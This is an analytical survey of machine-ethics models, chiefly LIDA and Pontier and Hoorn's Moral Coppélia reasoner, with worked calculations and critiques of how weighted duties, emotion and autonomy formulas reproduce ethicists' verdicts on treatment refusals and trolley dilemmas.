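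Wallach and colleagues end their version of the inner dialogue with "Etc., etc., etc." and don't say whether the employee copies the program. Their description can't settle this, because the outcome depends on activations that they never quantify. Suppose a codelet can win attention as long as its activation is at least 5, and loses 1 point with each win. An objector that starts at 8 can object four times. If the proposer starts at 7, it can propose copying only three times, so the objector outlasts it and the employee doesn't copy the program. If the proposer starts at 9, it can propose copying five times. The objector can't answer the fifth proposal, so the employee copies the program.

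No rule in LIDA is absolute. "Thou shalt not steal" works like one of Ross's prima facie duties, and much of its weight comes from emotion. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) say that the rule against killing, for example, would be hard to override because its links to feelings such as shame and fear give it a high activation.

They concede that such a process might be a mere battle of urges, but they count it as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. This is only partly convincing, because a good reason wins only if it has enough activation, and they do not explain how an agent would come to give sound reasons more activation than tempting ones. The design also oddly weakens an objection each time it wins, although a reason against stealing remains just as good when it comes up again.

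The utilitarian rule has no clear place in the design, because no component adds up benefits and harms for everyone affected. The agent can imagine the results of an action in the workspace before it acts. Wallach and colleagues compare this to an architect who imagines different floor plans for a house on a wooded lot, where she wants to save as many trees as possible. She evaluates the plans by functional, aesthetic and moral criteria, then chooses between them through the same process of proposals and objections. She has no formula for weighing the trees against other goals, such as a larger kitchen.

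### Learning after each broadcast

According to global workspace theory, attention is enough for learning, so LIDA learns after every broadcast. It freely creates new nodes, memories and action templates, which fade unless later cycles reinforce them. Stronger feelings increase learning up to a point, then interfere with it. Although activation passes between nodes, Wallach and colleagues do not classify LIDA as connectionist, because its main forms of learning add new elements or strengthen and weaken old ones rather than adjust the weights on links.

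Values are associations between feelings and things, people or actions, and the agent acquires them in the same way. If it repeatedly attends to something and a bad feeling together, the association lasts. The mechanism does not distinguish good values from bad ones. The researchers warn that the agent can come to associate negative feelings with people outside its group, leading to prejudice that top-down reflection would have to correct.

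In LIDA, rules can turn into habits. An agent that has often applied "thou shalt not steal" to software may form a new node that means "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", with links to negative feelings. The next time the temptation arises, this node becomes active during perception and keeps the proposers from suggesting the copy. The agent can also form a habit of copying software when the licence allows a second copy for home use. After it has deliberated about this case at least once and met it often enough, it can copy the program in a single cycle. Reasoning has more influence in LIDA than in Haidt's account, where it mostly comes after the verdict, because a conclusion the agent first reached slowly can later become a quick reaction.

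The agent also learns from results. With each action, LIDA creates a codelet that looks for differences between the expected and actual outcomes, and any difference makes the action more or less likely in similar situations. The agent can learn about morality this way only if its expectations include a moral outcome. If it expects only a working copy of Photoshop at home, and gets one, it finds no discrepancy and becomes no less likely to repeat the action. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA is "morally neutral" in itself, and that an agent might act on strong impulses without considering other people's needs. In 2011 they likened the training it would need to teaching a young adult to be considerate.

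### A design without verdicts

LIDA had produced no moral verdicts that researchers could compare with those of ethicists or ordinary people. Some parts of LIDA were running in 2010, and others existed only as designs. Much of what the agent needed to be a moral one was missing. Nobody had yet designed attention codelets for morally relevant information, such as the facial expression of a person affected by an action. LIDA had no theory of mind, though Wallach and colleagues thought they could build one from the existing modules. It also had no way to question its own rules.

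Wallach and colleagues also left open whether a symbol or formula could affect a decision as fully as a bodily feeling does. Anyone who represents emotion as a number in a model has to assume that it can, at least well enough for the model's purpose.

They defended the paper as a conceptual model. Philosophers and psychologists had stressed reasoning, sentiment or intuition, but there had been very little work on how these faculties might operate together. A shared design would also let researchers replace one module, such as the memory for events, with a better one from another laboratory, provided the replacement could exchange nodes with the rest. They called LIDA computational because its designers had planned every module to be implemented. They agreed that only a working agent could show whether it had any moral skill.

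This is a reasonable defence of their first aim, which was to outline a comprehensive approach. But the Photoshop example is too weak to achieve their second aim, which was to demonstrate that general mechanisms can make many moral decisions. It shows that LIDA's vocabulary can describe an inner debate, but the same vocabulary could describe the opposite outcome just as easily. The same is true of the footbridge case, where a strong aversion to pushing would lead to one verdict and a weak aversion to the other. MedEthEx covered only 18 cases, but in each it gave an answer that could have been wrong.

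In their 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues used LIDA to argue that consciousness has a function in most, if not all, moral decisions. In LIDA, "consciousness" means the broadcast, and the agent selects its actions after a broadcast, except for emergency reactions and ingrained habits. The conclusion therefore follows almost directly from the design, and it applies to people only if they work in a similar way. They left open whether a moral agent also needs subjective experience, such as feeling pain. Steve Torrance had argued that artificial humanoids are unlikely to be sentient and would therefore lack the empathy that moral agency requires. Wallach and colleagues took this view seriously but replied that not every moral problem calls for empathy.

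LIDA's designers acknowledged that, as of 2011, neither LIDA nor any other system meant to have general intelligence was fully implemented, so they could not know whether the design would cope with a complex environment full of other agents. In 2012, Pontier and Hoorn's *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* presented a hybrid that did return verdicts. This moral reasoner became part of Moral Coppélia.

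## Moral Coppélia's moral reasoner, 2012

Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner, built at VU University Amsterdam, deals with whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade the patient, the same dilemma as in MedEthEx. They chose medicine because they expected a shortage of care staff, and because care homes were already using robots such as Paro, a mechanical baby seal for people with Alzheimer's disease. They also thought that ethicists agree more often about medicine than about business or law. A doctor's goal is the patient's health, which is easy to defend, whereas a lawyer may have to help a guilty client.

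### Duties as weighted goals

The reasoner treats three duties as goals: autonomy (respecting the patient's decision), non-maleficence (keeping the patient from harm) and beneficence (improving the patient's life). Each goal has a weight for its importance, which Pontier and Hoorn call an ambition level. The weights are 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence.

For each action, the reasoner needs three inputs between −1 and 1, one per goal. An input of 1 means that the action fully serves the goal, and −1 means that it fully obstructs it. The reasoner multiplies each input by the goal's weight and adds up the results:

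Morality(action) = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence

The reasoner then adds 2 points to the total of any action whose autonomy input is 1, the highest possible value. It recommends the action with the highest total.

Pontier and Hoorn based the order of the weights on a consensus in medical ethics that Michael and Susan Anderson had described, the same principle that MedEthEx learned. This principle protects every fully autonomous refusal, so they concluded that autonomy matters most. For other refusals, any harm is enough to justify a challenge, but a loss of benefit has to be large, so they ranked non-maleficence above beneficence. They did not explain why the weights are 0.74 and 0.52 rather than, say, 0.8 and 0.6.

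### Six refusals of treatment

Pontier and Hoorn tested the reasoner on six cases, whose verdicts come from a 1989 book by the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Four of the six are MedEthEx's training cases, with each input exactly half the corresponding MedEthEx rating. The other two are variations on the case of the patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. In case 1, the patient refuses it out of an irrational fear of medicines, perhaps because a relative happened to die soon after taking one. In case 3, the patient objects for religious reasons, but the antibiotic would only prevent complications that are unlikely to be severe.

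In the table, each set of inputs lists autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence, in that order. The scores follow from the stated weights and the bonus.

| Case | Inputs for "try again" | Inputs for "accept" | Score of "try again" | Score of "accept" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrational fear of a life-saving antibiotic | −0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, −1, −1 | 0.76 | −0.76 | try again |
| 2. Religious objection to a life-saving antibiotic | −0.5, 1, 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 0.76 | 1.74 | accept |
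| 3. Religious objection to an antibiotic against mild complications | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | 2.37 | accept |
| 4. False rumours about a drug that relieves some symptoms | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.24 | 0.24 | accept |
| 5. Denial of an incurable cancer that chemotherapy would slow | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | −0.13 | try again |
| 6. Depression and refusal of surgery for a facial growth | −0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, −1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | try again |

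For the cancer patient in case 5, trying again goes against his stated wish, so its autonomy input is −0.5. It would prevent some harm and bring some benefit, because he could live a few months longer, so the other two inputs are both 0.5. The score is −0.5 + 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.5, or −0.5 + 0.37 + 0.26 = 0.13. Accepting the refusal scores 0.5 − 0.37 − 0.26 = −0.13, so the reasoner recommends trying again.

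In case 2, trying again scores −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting the refusal scores 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, so without the extra rule the health worker would have to try again. Because the refusal is fully autonomous, the rule raises the score of accepting it to 1.74.

Some of the published scores are slightly different, but none of the differences changes a verdict. For case 1, Pontier and Hoorn round −0.76 to −0.8, and for case 2 they print 1.70, probably because they rounded −0.26 to −0.3 before adding the bonus. Rounding doesn't explain the other two differences, which are 0.26 instead of 0.24 for accepting in case 4 and 0.04 instead of 0.02 for trying again in case 6. No single weight for beneficence gives both printed numbers, since case 4 would need 0.48 and case 6 0.54.

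In case 6, though, the reasoner only narrowly favours trying again. If the weight of beneficence were below 0.5 instead of 0.52, the reasoner would favour accepting the refusal. The ethicists argued for trying again because surgery could vastly improve the patient's life, so a near tie is a strange way to represent their view.

The reasoner agrees with the ethicists in all six cases, while a program that always prints "accept" would agree in three. But Pontier and Hoorn added the bonus because case 2 required it, so they fitted the model to these cases rather than holding them out as a test. The consensus they started from also gives all six verdicts when a person applies it without weights.

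The six cases do little to determine the weights. With the bonus in place, any weight for beneficence between 0.5 and 1 works, as long as the weights of beneficence and non-maleficence add up to more than 1 and are not large enough to overcome the bonus. Weights of 0.9 for beneficence and 0.2 for non-maleficence would reproduce every verdict, although they reverse the order Pontier and Hoorn considered correct.

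### Why the weights needed a bonus

No choice of weights could have made the bonus unnecessary. Let the weight of non-maleficence be n, the weight of beneficence be b, and the weight of autonomy be 1. Fixing autonomy's weight doesn't limit the argument, because multiplying all three weights by the same positive number never changes which action the reasoner chooses.

In case 2, accepting must score higher than trying again:

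1 − n − b > −0.5 + n + b, which means that n + b < 0.75.

In case 5, trying again must score higher than accepting:

−0.5 + 0.5n + 0.5b > 0.5 − 0.5n − 0.5b, which means that n + b > 1.

No two numbers can add up to both less than 0.75 and more than 1. The harm and benefit at stake are twice as large for the antibiotic as for the chemotherapy, but the gap between the two actions on autonomy grows only from 1 to 1.5. If a moderate harm outweighs a partly autonomous refusal, then on this scale a likely death must outweigh a fully autonomous one. The ethicists rejected that conclusion because they held that a fully autonomous refusal should be respected however much is at stake.

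This confirms the objection to weights that led Anderson and colleagues to learn logical rules for MedEthEx instead. Both conflicting cases were in MedEthEx's training set, with ratings in the same proportions, so the derivation proves that Anderson and colleagues were right about their own data. Pontier and Hoorn conceded that case 2 needed an extra rule, but pointed out that the other five cases did not.

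With the published weights, accepting the refusal in case 2 scores 1.02 points less than trying again, so any bonus above 1.02 would be enough to reverse the result. The harm and benefit inputs in case 2 are already as extreme as the scale allows, so a bonus of 2 ensures that the reasoner accepts every fully autonomous refusal. Autonomy is therefore a prima facie duty below its maximum value, but at the maximum it becomes a deontological rule that no amount of harm can override. Even if the religious patient's autonomy were 0.99 instead of 1, accepting would score −0.27, and the reasoner would recommend trying again.

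Because autonomy has a weight of 1, adding 2 points in the repair is the same as entering full autonomy as 3 instead of 1. A plain weighted sum can therefore match all six verdicts if the scale sets full autonomy at 3, so the Andersons' objection holds for their scale rather than for weighted sums in general.

Even with the bonus, the reasoner disagrees with the consensus in one of the 18 possible cases of this dilemma, which was not among the six. In this case, a patient refuses a preventive tablet because of a false rumour. Skipping it would cause him some harm, but taking it would not otherwise improve his life. The consensus is that the health worker should try again, because the refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm is enough to justify another attempt. The reasoner scores accepting the refusal at 0.5 − 0.37 = 0.13 and trying again at −0.13, so it recommends accepting. It would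 match the consensus here only if non-maleficence weighed more than autonomy, but Pontier and Hoorn had derived the opposite order of importance from the same consensus.

*Moral Coppélia*, a later description of the system by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, adds justice as a fourth and least important goal and gives the formula without the bonus. They may have left the bonus out of the paper for brevity, since without it the program would get case 2 wrong, and they report that it agreed with the ethicists in all six cases.

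### Duties as an estimate of utility

Pontier and Hoorn describe the reasoner as partly utilitarian. It is meant to produce as much utility, or well-being, as possible for everyone. They say that working out all the consequences of an action for everyone in a complex situation would take too much computation, so the reasoner estimates the result from the three duties.

Pontier and Hoorn defend this shortcut with the example of killing one person to save five. If only the immediate deaths count, the killing leaves four more people alive. But they doubt that people could approve of it without finding other killings more acceptable too. A world in which people feel such killings are wrong would then probably contain more well-being, even though the feeling leads to a worse result in this one case. On this view, following duties can produce more utility than trying to calculate it directly.

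This is a reasonable argument for having some duties, but it doesn't show that these three duties, with these weights, estimate utility well. Checking that would require a separate measurement of utility, and Pontier and Hoorn did not calculate the utility of either action in any of their cases. They compared the reasoner with ethicists, who accept the religious patient's refusal because he has a right to decide what happens to his body, rather than because of total well-being.

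The scores are also hard to interpret as amounts of utility. Cases 1 and 2 involve the same infection, antibiotic and likely death, and differ only in the reason for the refusal, but the score for accepting the refusal is 2.5 points higher in case 2. Changing the harm and benefit inputs from −1 to 1, which represents going from a likely death to a likely cure, changes the score by 2.52 points. If the score measured utility, replacing an irrational fear with a religious conviction would do about as much good as saving the patient's life.

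Pontier and Hoorn chose the bonus so that nobody would question a fully autonomous decision. They did not derive it from any estimate of trust. A defender could still argue, perhaps correctly, that people are more willing to see a doctor if they trust doctors to respect their convictions, and that this trust prevents many deaths.

The reasoner also has no separate inputs for people other than the patient. In Jeremy, the Andersons' utilitarian program, a user could enter the grief of the patient's children and how likely it was. In Moral Coppélia's reasoner, a user could at most let the inputs for harm and benefit reflect several people at once. But one likely death already counts as −1, the bottom of the scale, so a second death could not lower the score further.

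The reasoner is more accurately described as a system of weighted prima facie duties with one absolute rule than as a utilitarian system. It resembles utilitarianism mainly in adding numbers and picking the largest total. Beneficence and non-maleficence concern consequences, and Anderson and colleagues trace both to utilitarianism. Even for these duties, though, the reasoner departs from a utilitarian rule by counting a given amount of harm about 1.4 times as much as the same amount of benefit.

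### A network that does not learn

Pontier and Hoorn also call the reasoner connectionist and draw it as a network. Links run from the three goals to the possible actions, and the strength of each link is the believed effect of the action on the goal. A final unit adds the bonus and picks the action with the highest activation.

Pontier and Hoorn chose this form partly because Wallach and colleagues had argued that moral machines would need to combine bottom-up and top-down methods. They offered the reasoner as a first attempt, with the network as the bottom-up part and the duties as the top-down part. They also had a more practical reason, which was to connect the reasoner to Silicon Coppélia, their existing model of emotion. Silicon Coppélia already calculated how useful an action would be to the agent itself by multiplying beliefs by ambition levels. The moral reasoner does the same for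 moral goals, so the two would be easy to join.

The reasoner is connectionist only in the weak sense that simple units pass weighted numbers to one another. Its links are unusual because, in Pontier and Hoorn's drawing, they hold the facts of the current case and so change from patient to patient. In the small trolley network, the weights on the links held what the network had learned and stayed the same across cases. The importance of the reasoner's goals also stays the same across cases, but Pontier and Hoorn set it by hand.

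The reasoner's inputs were also supplied from outside. Buchanan and Brock's analysis had already established whether each refusal was fully autonomous and how much harm and benefit was at stake. Making those judgements is most of the moral reasoning in these cases, and the reasoner does only the final weighing. Silicon Coppélia has a feedback loop that can learn an individual patient's preferences, but nothing in the moral reasoner changes with experience.

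The reasoner could not easily have learned the six verdicts anyway. If a programmer removed the bonus and applied the correction procedure from the trolley network, the procedure would never finish, because every correction for the religious patient would lower n and b and every correction for the cancer patient would raise them again.

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, built a network that did learn how to weigh the same three principles. Their program, METHAD, has 21 nodes, each with a fixed meaning, and 54 links. A user enters facts such as the patient's ability to make decisions and the expected gain in life expectancy, which feed into the nodes for the principles. The output is a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). A genetic algorithm set the weights by starting with random guesses, keeping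 those that came closest to the correct answers, and combining and altering them over many generations.

The researchers had 69 cases from published collections. Where a source gave no clear solution, their own ethics team decided what a hospital ethics committee would most likely recommend. They trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits and training ten models for each. It agreed with the ethicists' answers in 92% of the training cases but only 75% of the held-out ones. Given this drop, Pontier and Hoorn's perfect score on six cases is weak evidence of how their model would do on new ones.

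METHAD also erred on competent patients who refuse very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. Its output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high, meaning too favourable to treating them against their will. In many training cases, a large medical benefit had been a reason to treat, and the algorithm did not learn that autonomy could override it. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding more cases in which autonomy is decisive. Pontier and Hoorn had dealt with the same problem by writing a rule.

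### Doubts about the experts

Pontier and Hoorn had doubts about their own standard of correctness. Although they did not ask any laypeople, they thought that most might want a health worker to question a refusal of life-saving medicine, and that nobody would find this inhuman. Without the bonus, the reasoner tries again in case 2, and they suggested that this version might arguably simulate human moral reasoning.

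Page (2012), in *The four principles*, asked 94 first-year psychology students in Australia to choose between pairs of ethical principles and calculated a weight for each principle from their choices. The average weights were 0.25 for non-maleficence, 0.16 for autonomy and 0.15 for beneficence, with the rest going to justice, confidentiality and truth-telling. Scaling autonomy up to 1 makes non-maleficence about 1.56 and beneficence about 0.94. With these weights, the reasoner's decisions still match the ethicists' in five cases. In case 2 it recommends trying again, by 2 points to 0.5, even though accepting gets the bonus.

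Pontier and Hoorn suspected this of laypeople, but the result depends on how autonomy is weighted. They regard confidentiality and truthfulness as parts of autonomy, and adding the students' weights for those two raises the weight of autonomy to 0.44. The reasoner's output is then to accept the religious patient's refusal, but its outputs on the cancer and the facial growth differ from the ethicists' judgements.

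Page also asked the students to judge four medical scenarios, including a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses, and found no significant correlation between their judgements and the weights they gave the principles. She suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle matters. If so, a model with fixed weights would predict laypeople's verdicts badly, whatever the weights are. However, the students' choices between principles were quite inconsistent, so the measurement may have been too noisy to reveal a modest relationship.

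Medical professionals disagree as well. Pontier and Hoorn cite work by Aimee van Wynsberghe, who found that the ranking and meaning of values vary with the kind of care, the task, the carer and the patient. They also mention TUG, a hospital robot that workers on a postnatal ward loved. Workers on an oncology ward found it rude and annoying, and some kicked it.

They also questioned whether anyone's decision is ever fully autonomous. The definition they use requires the patient to understand the situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The religious patient in case 2 might be under pressure from a religious leader. If a health worker therefore lowered his autonomy from 1 to 0.5, his inputs would be identical to those of the frightened patient in case 1, and the verdict would change to "try again". The verdict therefore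 depends on a judgement that the health worker must make without help from the reasoner.

Euthanasia raises a similar difficulty. Pontier and Hoorn note that a fully autonomous request to die would have the same inputs as case 2, because the patient's own decision leads to his death. The reasoner would therefore recommend granting it, although active euthanasia is illegal in many countries. Countries that allow it usually require hopeless suffering, but suffering is an internal constraint, so it would make the decision less than fully autonomous and remove the bonus. However, death might not count as harm to someone suffering hopelessly, which would favour granting the request.

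Pontier and Hoorn present this as a conflict between medical ethics and the law. It also shows that the reasoner has no input for the difference between letting a patient die and killing him. The reasoner therefore cannot represent why a doctor can consistently accept a patient's refusal of an antibiotic and decline to give a lethal injection.

Despite these doubts, Pontier and Hoorn supported strict ethical codes in health care, because acting on a consensus prevents conflicts and unnecessary harm. Some doctors may want to keep pressing a patient to take a life-saving drug and hold back only because of their guidelines, and a robot could follow the same guidelines. Pontier and Hoorn hoped that machines would eventually behave better than people, who are often not impartial. Their experiments did not test this, because none of the six cases gives the health worker a personal interest in the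 outcome and no human participants judged the cases for comparison.

Pontier and Hoorn thought morality should have more authority in some machines than in others. In a program that advises doctors, the moral score should always determine the choice when duties conflict, and ethicists might need to add more rules. A companion robot could treat moral goals more like its other goals, and an entertainment character could be a little naughty, since audiences may find perfect characters boring. For such uses, they planned to make the moral score one of several influences on Silicon Coppélia's choices, alongside its simulated feelings.

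## Adding emotion, two kinds of autonomy and personality, 2012 to 2014

In the 2012 moral reasoner, a patient's fear counts only because it makes her refusal less autonomous, and the health worker has no feelings. Critics complained that rational models of this kind describe how an ethics committee should decide, not how people actually decide. In response, Pontier and colleagues had by 2014 connected the reasoner to Silicon Coppélia, a model of emotion, split autonomy into two parts and made the weight of morality depend on a personality trait. They compared the results with majority judgements in trolley dilemmas, rulings of Dutch health courts and the answers of 153 people who imagined committing a crime.

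### Silicon Coppélia

Silicon Coppélia is a program named after a dancing doll with whom a man falls in love. It makes an artificial agent respond to a person roughly as people respond to film heroes, robots and on-screen assistants, using numbers to represent the agent's "feelings" and "beliefs". Hoorn, Baier and colleagues, in *Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process*, trace the program to two decades of research on how people respond to such characters.

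The agent first rates the features of the person it is dealing with as morally good or bad, beautiful or ugly, realistic or unrealistic, and as aids or obstacles to its goals. The same feature can count both for and against. For example, a woman may confide in a robot because she assumes it doesn't gossip, but still worry that it is spying on her.

The agent then compares the features with its own goals. A feature's relevance to a goal determines how strong the feeling becomes, and its expected effect on the goal determines whether the feeling is pleasant. A robot's bad legs don't matter to someone who wants to talk to it, but they disappoint someone who wants to walk in the park with it.

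These comparisons produce two feelings towards the other party: involvement, which is warmth and a tendency to approach, and distance, which is coldness and a tendency to avoid. An agent can have both at once, as people do towards what Hoorn and colleagues call "a friend that you keep at a distance".

In the version that Pontier and colleagues combined with the moral reasoner, the agent prefers actions whose positivity roughly matches its involvement and whose negativity roughly matches its distance. An agent with an involvement of 0.8 and a distance of 0.1 would rather compliment someone than reproach them. An adjustable bias makes some agents friendlier by default, a simple form of personality.

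The agent also has a self-interested side. For each of its goals it calculates

Expected utility = belief that the action helps the goal × ambition for the goal

Ambition ranges from −1, for something the agent badly wants to avoid, to 1. Suppose a shoplifter wants a pair of headphones (ambition 0.6) and is fairly sure that stealing would get them (belief 0.9). That goal contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If his ambition for being caught is −1 and his belief that stealing would get him caught is 0.3, that contributes −0.3, and the total for the theft is 0.24. The moral reasoner does the same calculation for duties to the patient.

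After each action, the agent assesses the new situation, including the action's result. Pontier and Hoorn say a robot can use this feedback to learn what an individual patient prefers. For example, if a patient turns away whenever the robot jokes, it could lower its belief that joking helps to keep her company. From what Pontier and colleagues describe, none of the three comparisons depended on such learning.

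### Choosing an action for how it will feel

At first, Silicon Coppélia regulated its emotions only indirectly, by choosing actions that served its goals, which was expected to produce pleasant emotions. But people also choose situations for the emotions they expect to feel in them, which psychologists call situation selection. To model this, Pontier and colleagues gave the agent beliefs about how strongly each action leads to each emotion, such as a belief that shoplifting leads to excitement at a level of 0.6.

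Some of the agent's present emotion will still be there after the action. A persistency factor, p, sets how much:

Expected emotion = (1 − p) × believed emotion + p × current emotion

The agent also has a desired level for every emotion. It multiplies the gap between the desired and expected levels by a weight for that emotion, and subtracts the total from 1:

Expected emotional state = 1 − sum of (weight × gap)

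A score near 1 means that the agent expects to feel as it wants to feel. Suppose p is 0.5, the shoplifter's current excitement is 0.2 and he wants it to be 0.7. His expected excitement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.3. If he also expects a fear level of 0.4 but wants 0.1, the gap for fear is also 0.3. With a weight of 0.5 for each emotion, the expected emotional state is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.7.

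This works only if every gap counts as positive. The printed formula subtracts the expected level from the desired one and keeps the sign, so the shoplifter's missing excitement (0.3) and surplus fear (−0.3) would cancel out and give shoplifting a perfect score of 1. An action that brought only unwanted fear would score above 1, the intended maximum. Pontier and colleagues presumably meant the size of the gap.

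Morality, self-interest and emotion then come together in one number:

Expected satisfaction = w₁ × morality + w₂ × expected utility + w₃ × expected emotional state

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected satisfaction. The formula uses the emotion the agent predicts it will feel after acting, whereas the alarm in the dual-process theory goes off while the person is still deciding. An agent with this formula refuses to push the man off the footbridge partly to avoid feeling bad afterwards.

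The agent's current mood also affects its choices less than one would expect from the formulas. It adds the same amount, p × current emotion, to what the agent expects from every option. If every option would leave the agent more afraid than it wants to be, as seems likely in most dilemmas, that amount lowers all the scores equally, and a terrified agent ranks the options as a calm one would. The mood can change the ranking only when it pushes some options past the desired level and not others.

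### The trolley pair with emotion switched on

The moral reasoner alone could not reproduce the majority judgement in both trolley cases, because its moral inputs are the same in each. Pontier and colleagues report that the combined system matched both judgements, turning the trolley but not pushing the man. The 2014 paper gives no input values for this simulation, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

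Suppose the morality score is 0.8 for saving the five, by either method, and 0.2 for doing nothing. The agent gains nothing for itself whatever it does, so expected utility does not affect its choice. The only emotion is distress, with a desired level of 0, a current level of 0.5 and a persistency of 0.2.

| Action | Morality | Believed distress | Expected distress | Expected emotional state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
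| Turn the trolley | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Push the man | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For pushing, the expected distress is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which leaves an emotional state of 0.1.

Let w be the weight of emotion and 1 − w the weight of morality. If both are 0.5, pushing scores 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 and doing nothing scores 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, so the agent pushes the man. If w rises to 0.7, pushing scores 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31 and doing nothing scores 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.41, so the agent does nothing. The choice changes at w = 0.6, where both options score 0.38. In the switch case, emotion favours neither option, so the agent turns the trolley at any weight below 1. Every w between 0.6 and 1 therefore matches the majority judgement in both cases.

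The agent's change of decision depends on the value the programmer enters for doing nothing. Standing by while five people die might be just as distressing as pushing one man. If the programmer enters 1 for doing nothing as well, the emotional state for that option falls to 0.1. Emotion then no longer counts against pushing, and the agent pushes the man at every weight below 1.

Two known verdicts can't test a model with this many adjustable values. Even with a single emotion, the programmer chooses three believed levels of distress, a desired level, a current level, a persistency and the balance between the weights. With w at 0.7, swapping the distress values for turning and pushing produces an agent that pushes the man but refuses to turn the trolley, a combination that hardly anyone defends. Setting both values to 1 produces an agent that refuses to do either. The programmer could therefore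 have made the combined system fit any pair of answers. The failure of the reasoner alone is more informative, because that program had no numbers that could have been adjusted to produce the known verdicts.

The simulation would be a test only if someone set the distress values by a rule and applied that rule to new cases. Pontier and colleagues come close to proposing one. Greene and colleagues had stressed the thought of pushing the man off the footbridge. Pontier's group argues that distance matters instead, because the man is standing close by and the people on the tracks are far away. A rule that based distress on closeness would match people's judgements in the loop case, where the victim is on a distant track and majorities accept his death.

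A rule based on bodily force gives the right answer there too. The original pair of dilemmas can't show whether force or closeness matters, because the man who must be pushed is also the man who is near. A third dilemma could test this by having the agent stand beside the man and drop him onto the track through a trapdoor by pressing a button. If closeness is what matters, people should object to the button as much as to the push. Bago and colleagues found an effect of physical force in their large international study, which suggests that force is at least part of the explanation.

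Pontier and colleagues also use "close" to mean emotionally close. They compare the trolley cases to a nurse's choice between feeding five patients and helping one who needs the toilet. They suggest that most people would feed the five, but not if the one were their own little girl. This closeness comes from love and doesn't depend on where the girl is in the ward. Silicon Coppélia can represent love through involvement, but it has no input for physical distance. Their explanation of the footbridge case therefore needs an extra rule that turns physical nearness into feeling, and the 2014 paper doesn't state one.

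### Two kinds of autonomy

The 2012 reasoner took in a patient's autonomy as a single number. Pontier and colleagues later broke autonomy down into parts, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, or freedom from interference by others, and positive freedom, or the ability to make a meaningful choice of one's own. A patient whose doctors lock her in a ward lacks negative freedom, while one who is too confused to understand her options lacks positive freedom, even if nobody interferes with her.

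Positive autonomy has three components, each between 0 and 1:

Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Positive autonomy is a product, so it is zero if any of its factors is zero. A person needs both information about the treatment and the ability to think it through, and neither helps without the other. Negative autonomy is a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity, because a person who has lost some privacy may still be largely in charge of her life. Overall autonomy is the product of the two kinds.

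The distinction matters most when a court or a doctor restricts someone's freedom now so that she can choose better later, as in the rehabilitation clinics that Pontier and colleagues mention. Suppose that a woman with an addiction scores 0.9 for information, 0.5 for cognitive functioning and 0.4 for reflection (these numbers are invented too). Her positive autonomy is 0.18. While nobody restricts her, her negative autonomy is 1, so her overall autonomy is also 0.18. Compulsory admission cuts her negative autonomy to 0.5 and her overall autonomy to 0.09. After a few months, her cognitive functioning and reflection both rise to 0.8, which raises her positive autonomy to 0.58. Her overall autonomy is 0.29 inside the clinic and 0.58 once she leaves.

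Compulsory treatment therefore looks wrong on the first day but right after three months. The formulas contain no term for time, so whoever enters the numbers chooses the point at which the treatment is judged.

The product is also a strict standard, since a patient who scores 0.9 on all three components has a positive autonomy of only 0.73. Combining this formula with the 2012 reasoner's bonus for full autonomy would leave almost everyone unprotected. That includes the Jehovah's Witnesses whom Pontier and colleagues cite as an example of people who, after reflection, accept a health risk by refusing blood transfusions. They also describe the calculation inconsistently. In one passage they multiply the two kinds of autonomy, and in another they add up all six components as separate moral goals, which would let plenty of information make up for a complete lack of reflection.

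The researchers applied the system to cases from Dutch health courts. *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy* reports that the system matched the judge's decision in "a number of law cases". In some, the patient's long-term positive autonomy outweighed short-term freedom, and coercion seemed justified.

Judges are a different standard from ethicists, because a judge has to apply the law even where she would prefer another outcome. In some ways they are a better standard, since they decided real disputes before anyone ran the program. But a ruling usually explains how well the patient understood her situation, and a researcher who turns that explanation into six numbers already knows the outcome, which may influence the numbers. A fairer comparison would have people who had no part in designing the model choose the numbers from the facts, without seeing the ruling. It would also need a baseline,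 such as a program that always prints "approve".

*Robots That Stimulate Autonomy* suggests using the system in robots that try to persuade patients to make healthier choices, where positive autonomy could do harm. Pontier and colleagues acknowledge that people often invoke positive autonomy as a reason not to follow a patient's unhealthy wishes, which brings it close to beneficence. They insist that the two differ because a person can think carefully and still choose a risk. The formula distinguishes them only if the score for reflection doesn't depend on what the patient decides. If a designer treats refusing a sensible treatment as a sign of poor reflection, the patient's refusal lowers her autonomy score and gives the robot a reason to keep pressing her.

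### Honest people and hypothetical crimes

The last addition came from criminology. Rational choice theories of crime assume that people offend when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. Van Gelder's *Beyond Rational Choice* adds feelings to this calculation, distinguishing "cool" cognition from "hot" affect. As Pontier and colleagues explain it, people in the cool mode respond to the likelihood and severity of punishment and consider the long term. In the hot mode, they concentrate on the here and now and barely respond to probabilities, which may be why harsher sentences do little to reduce crime.

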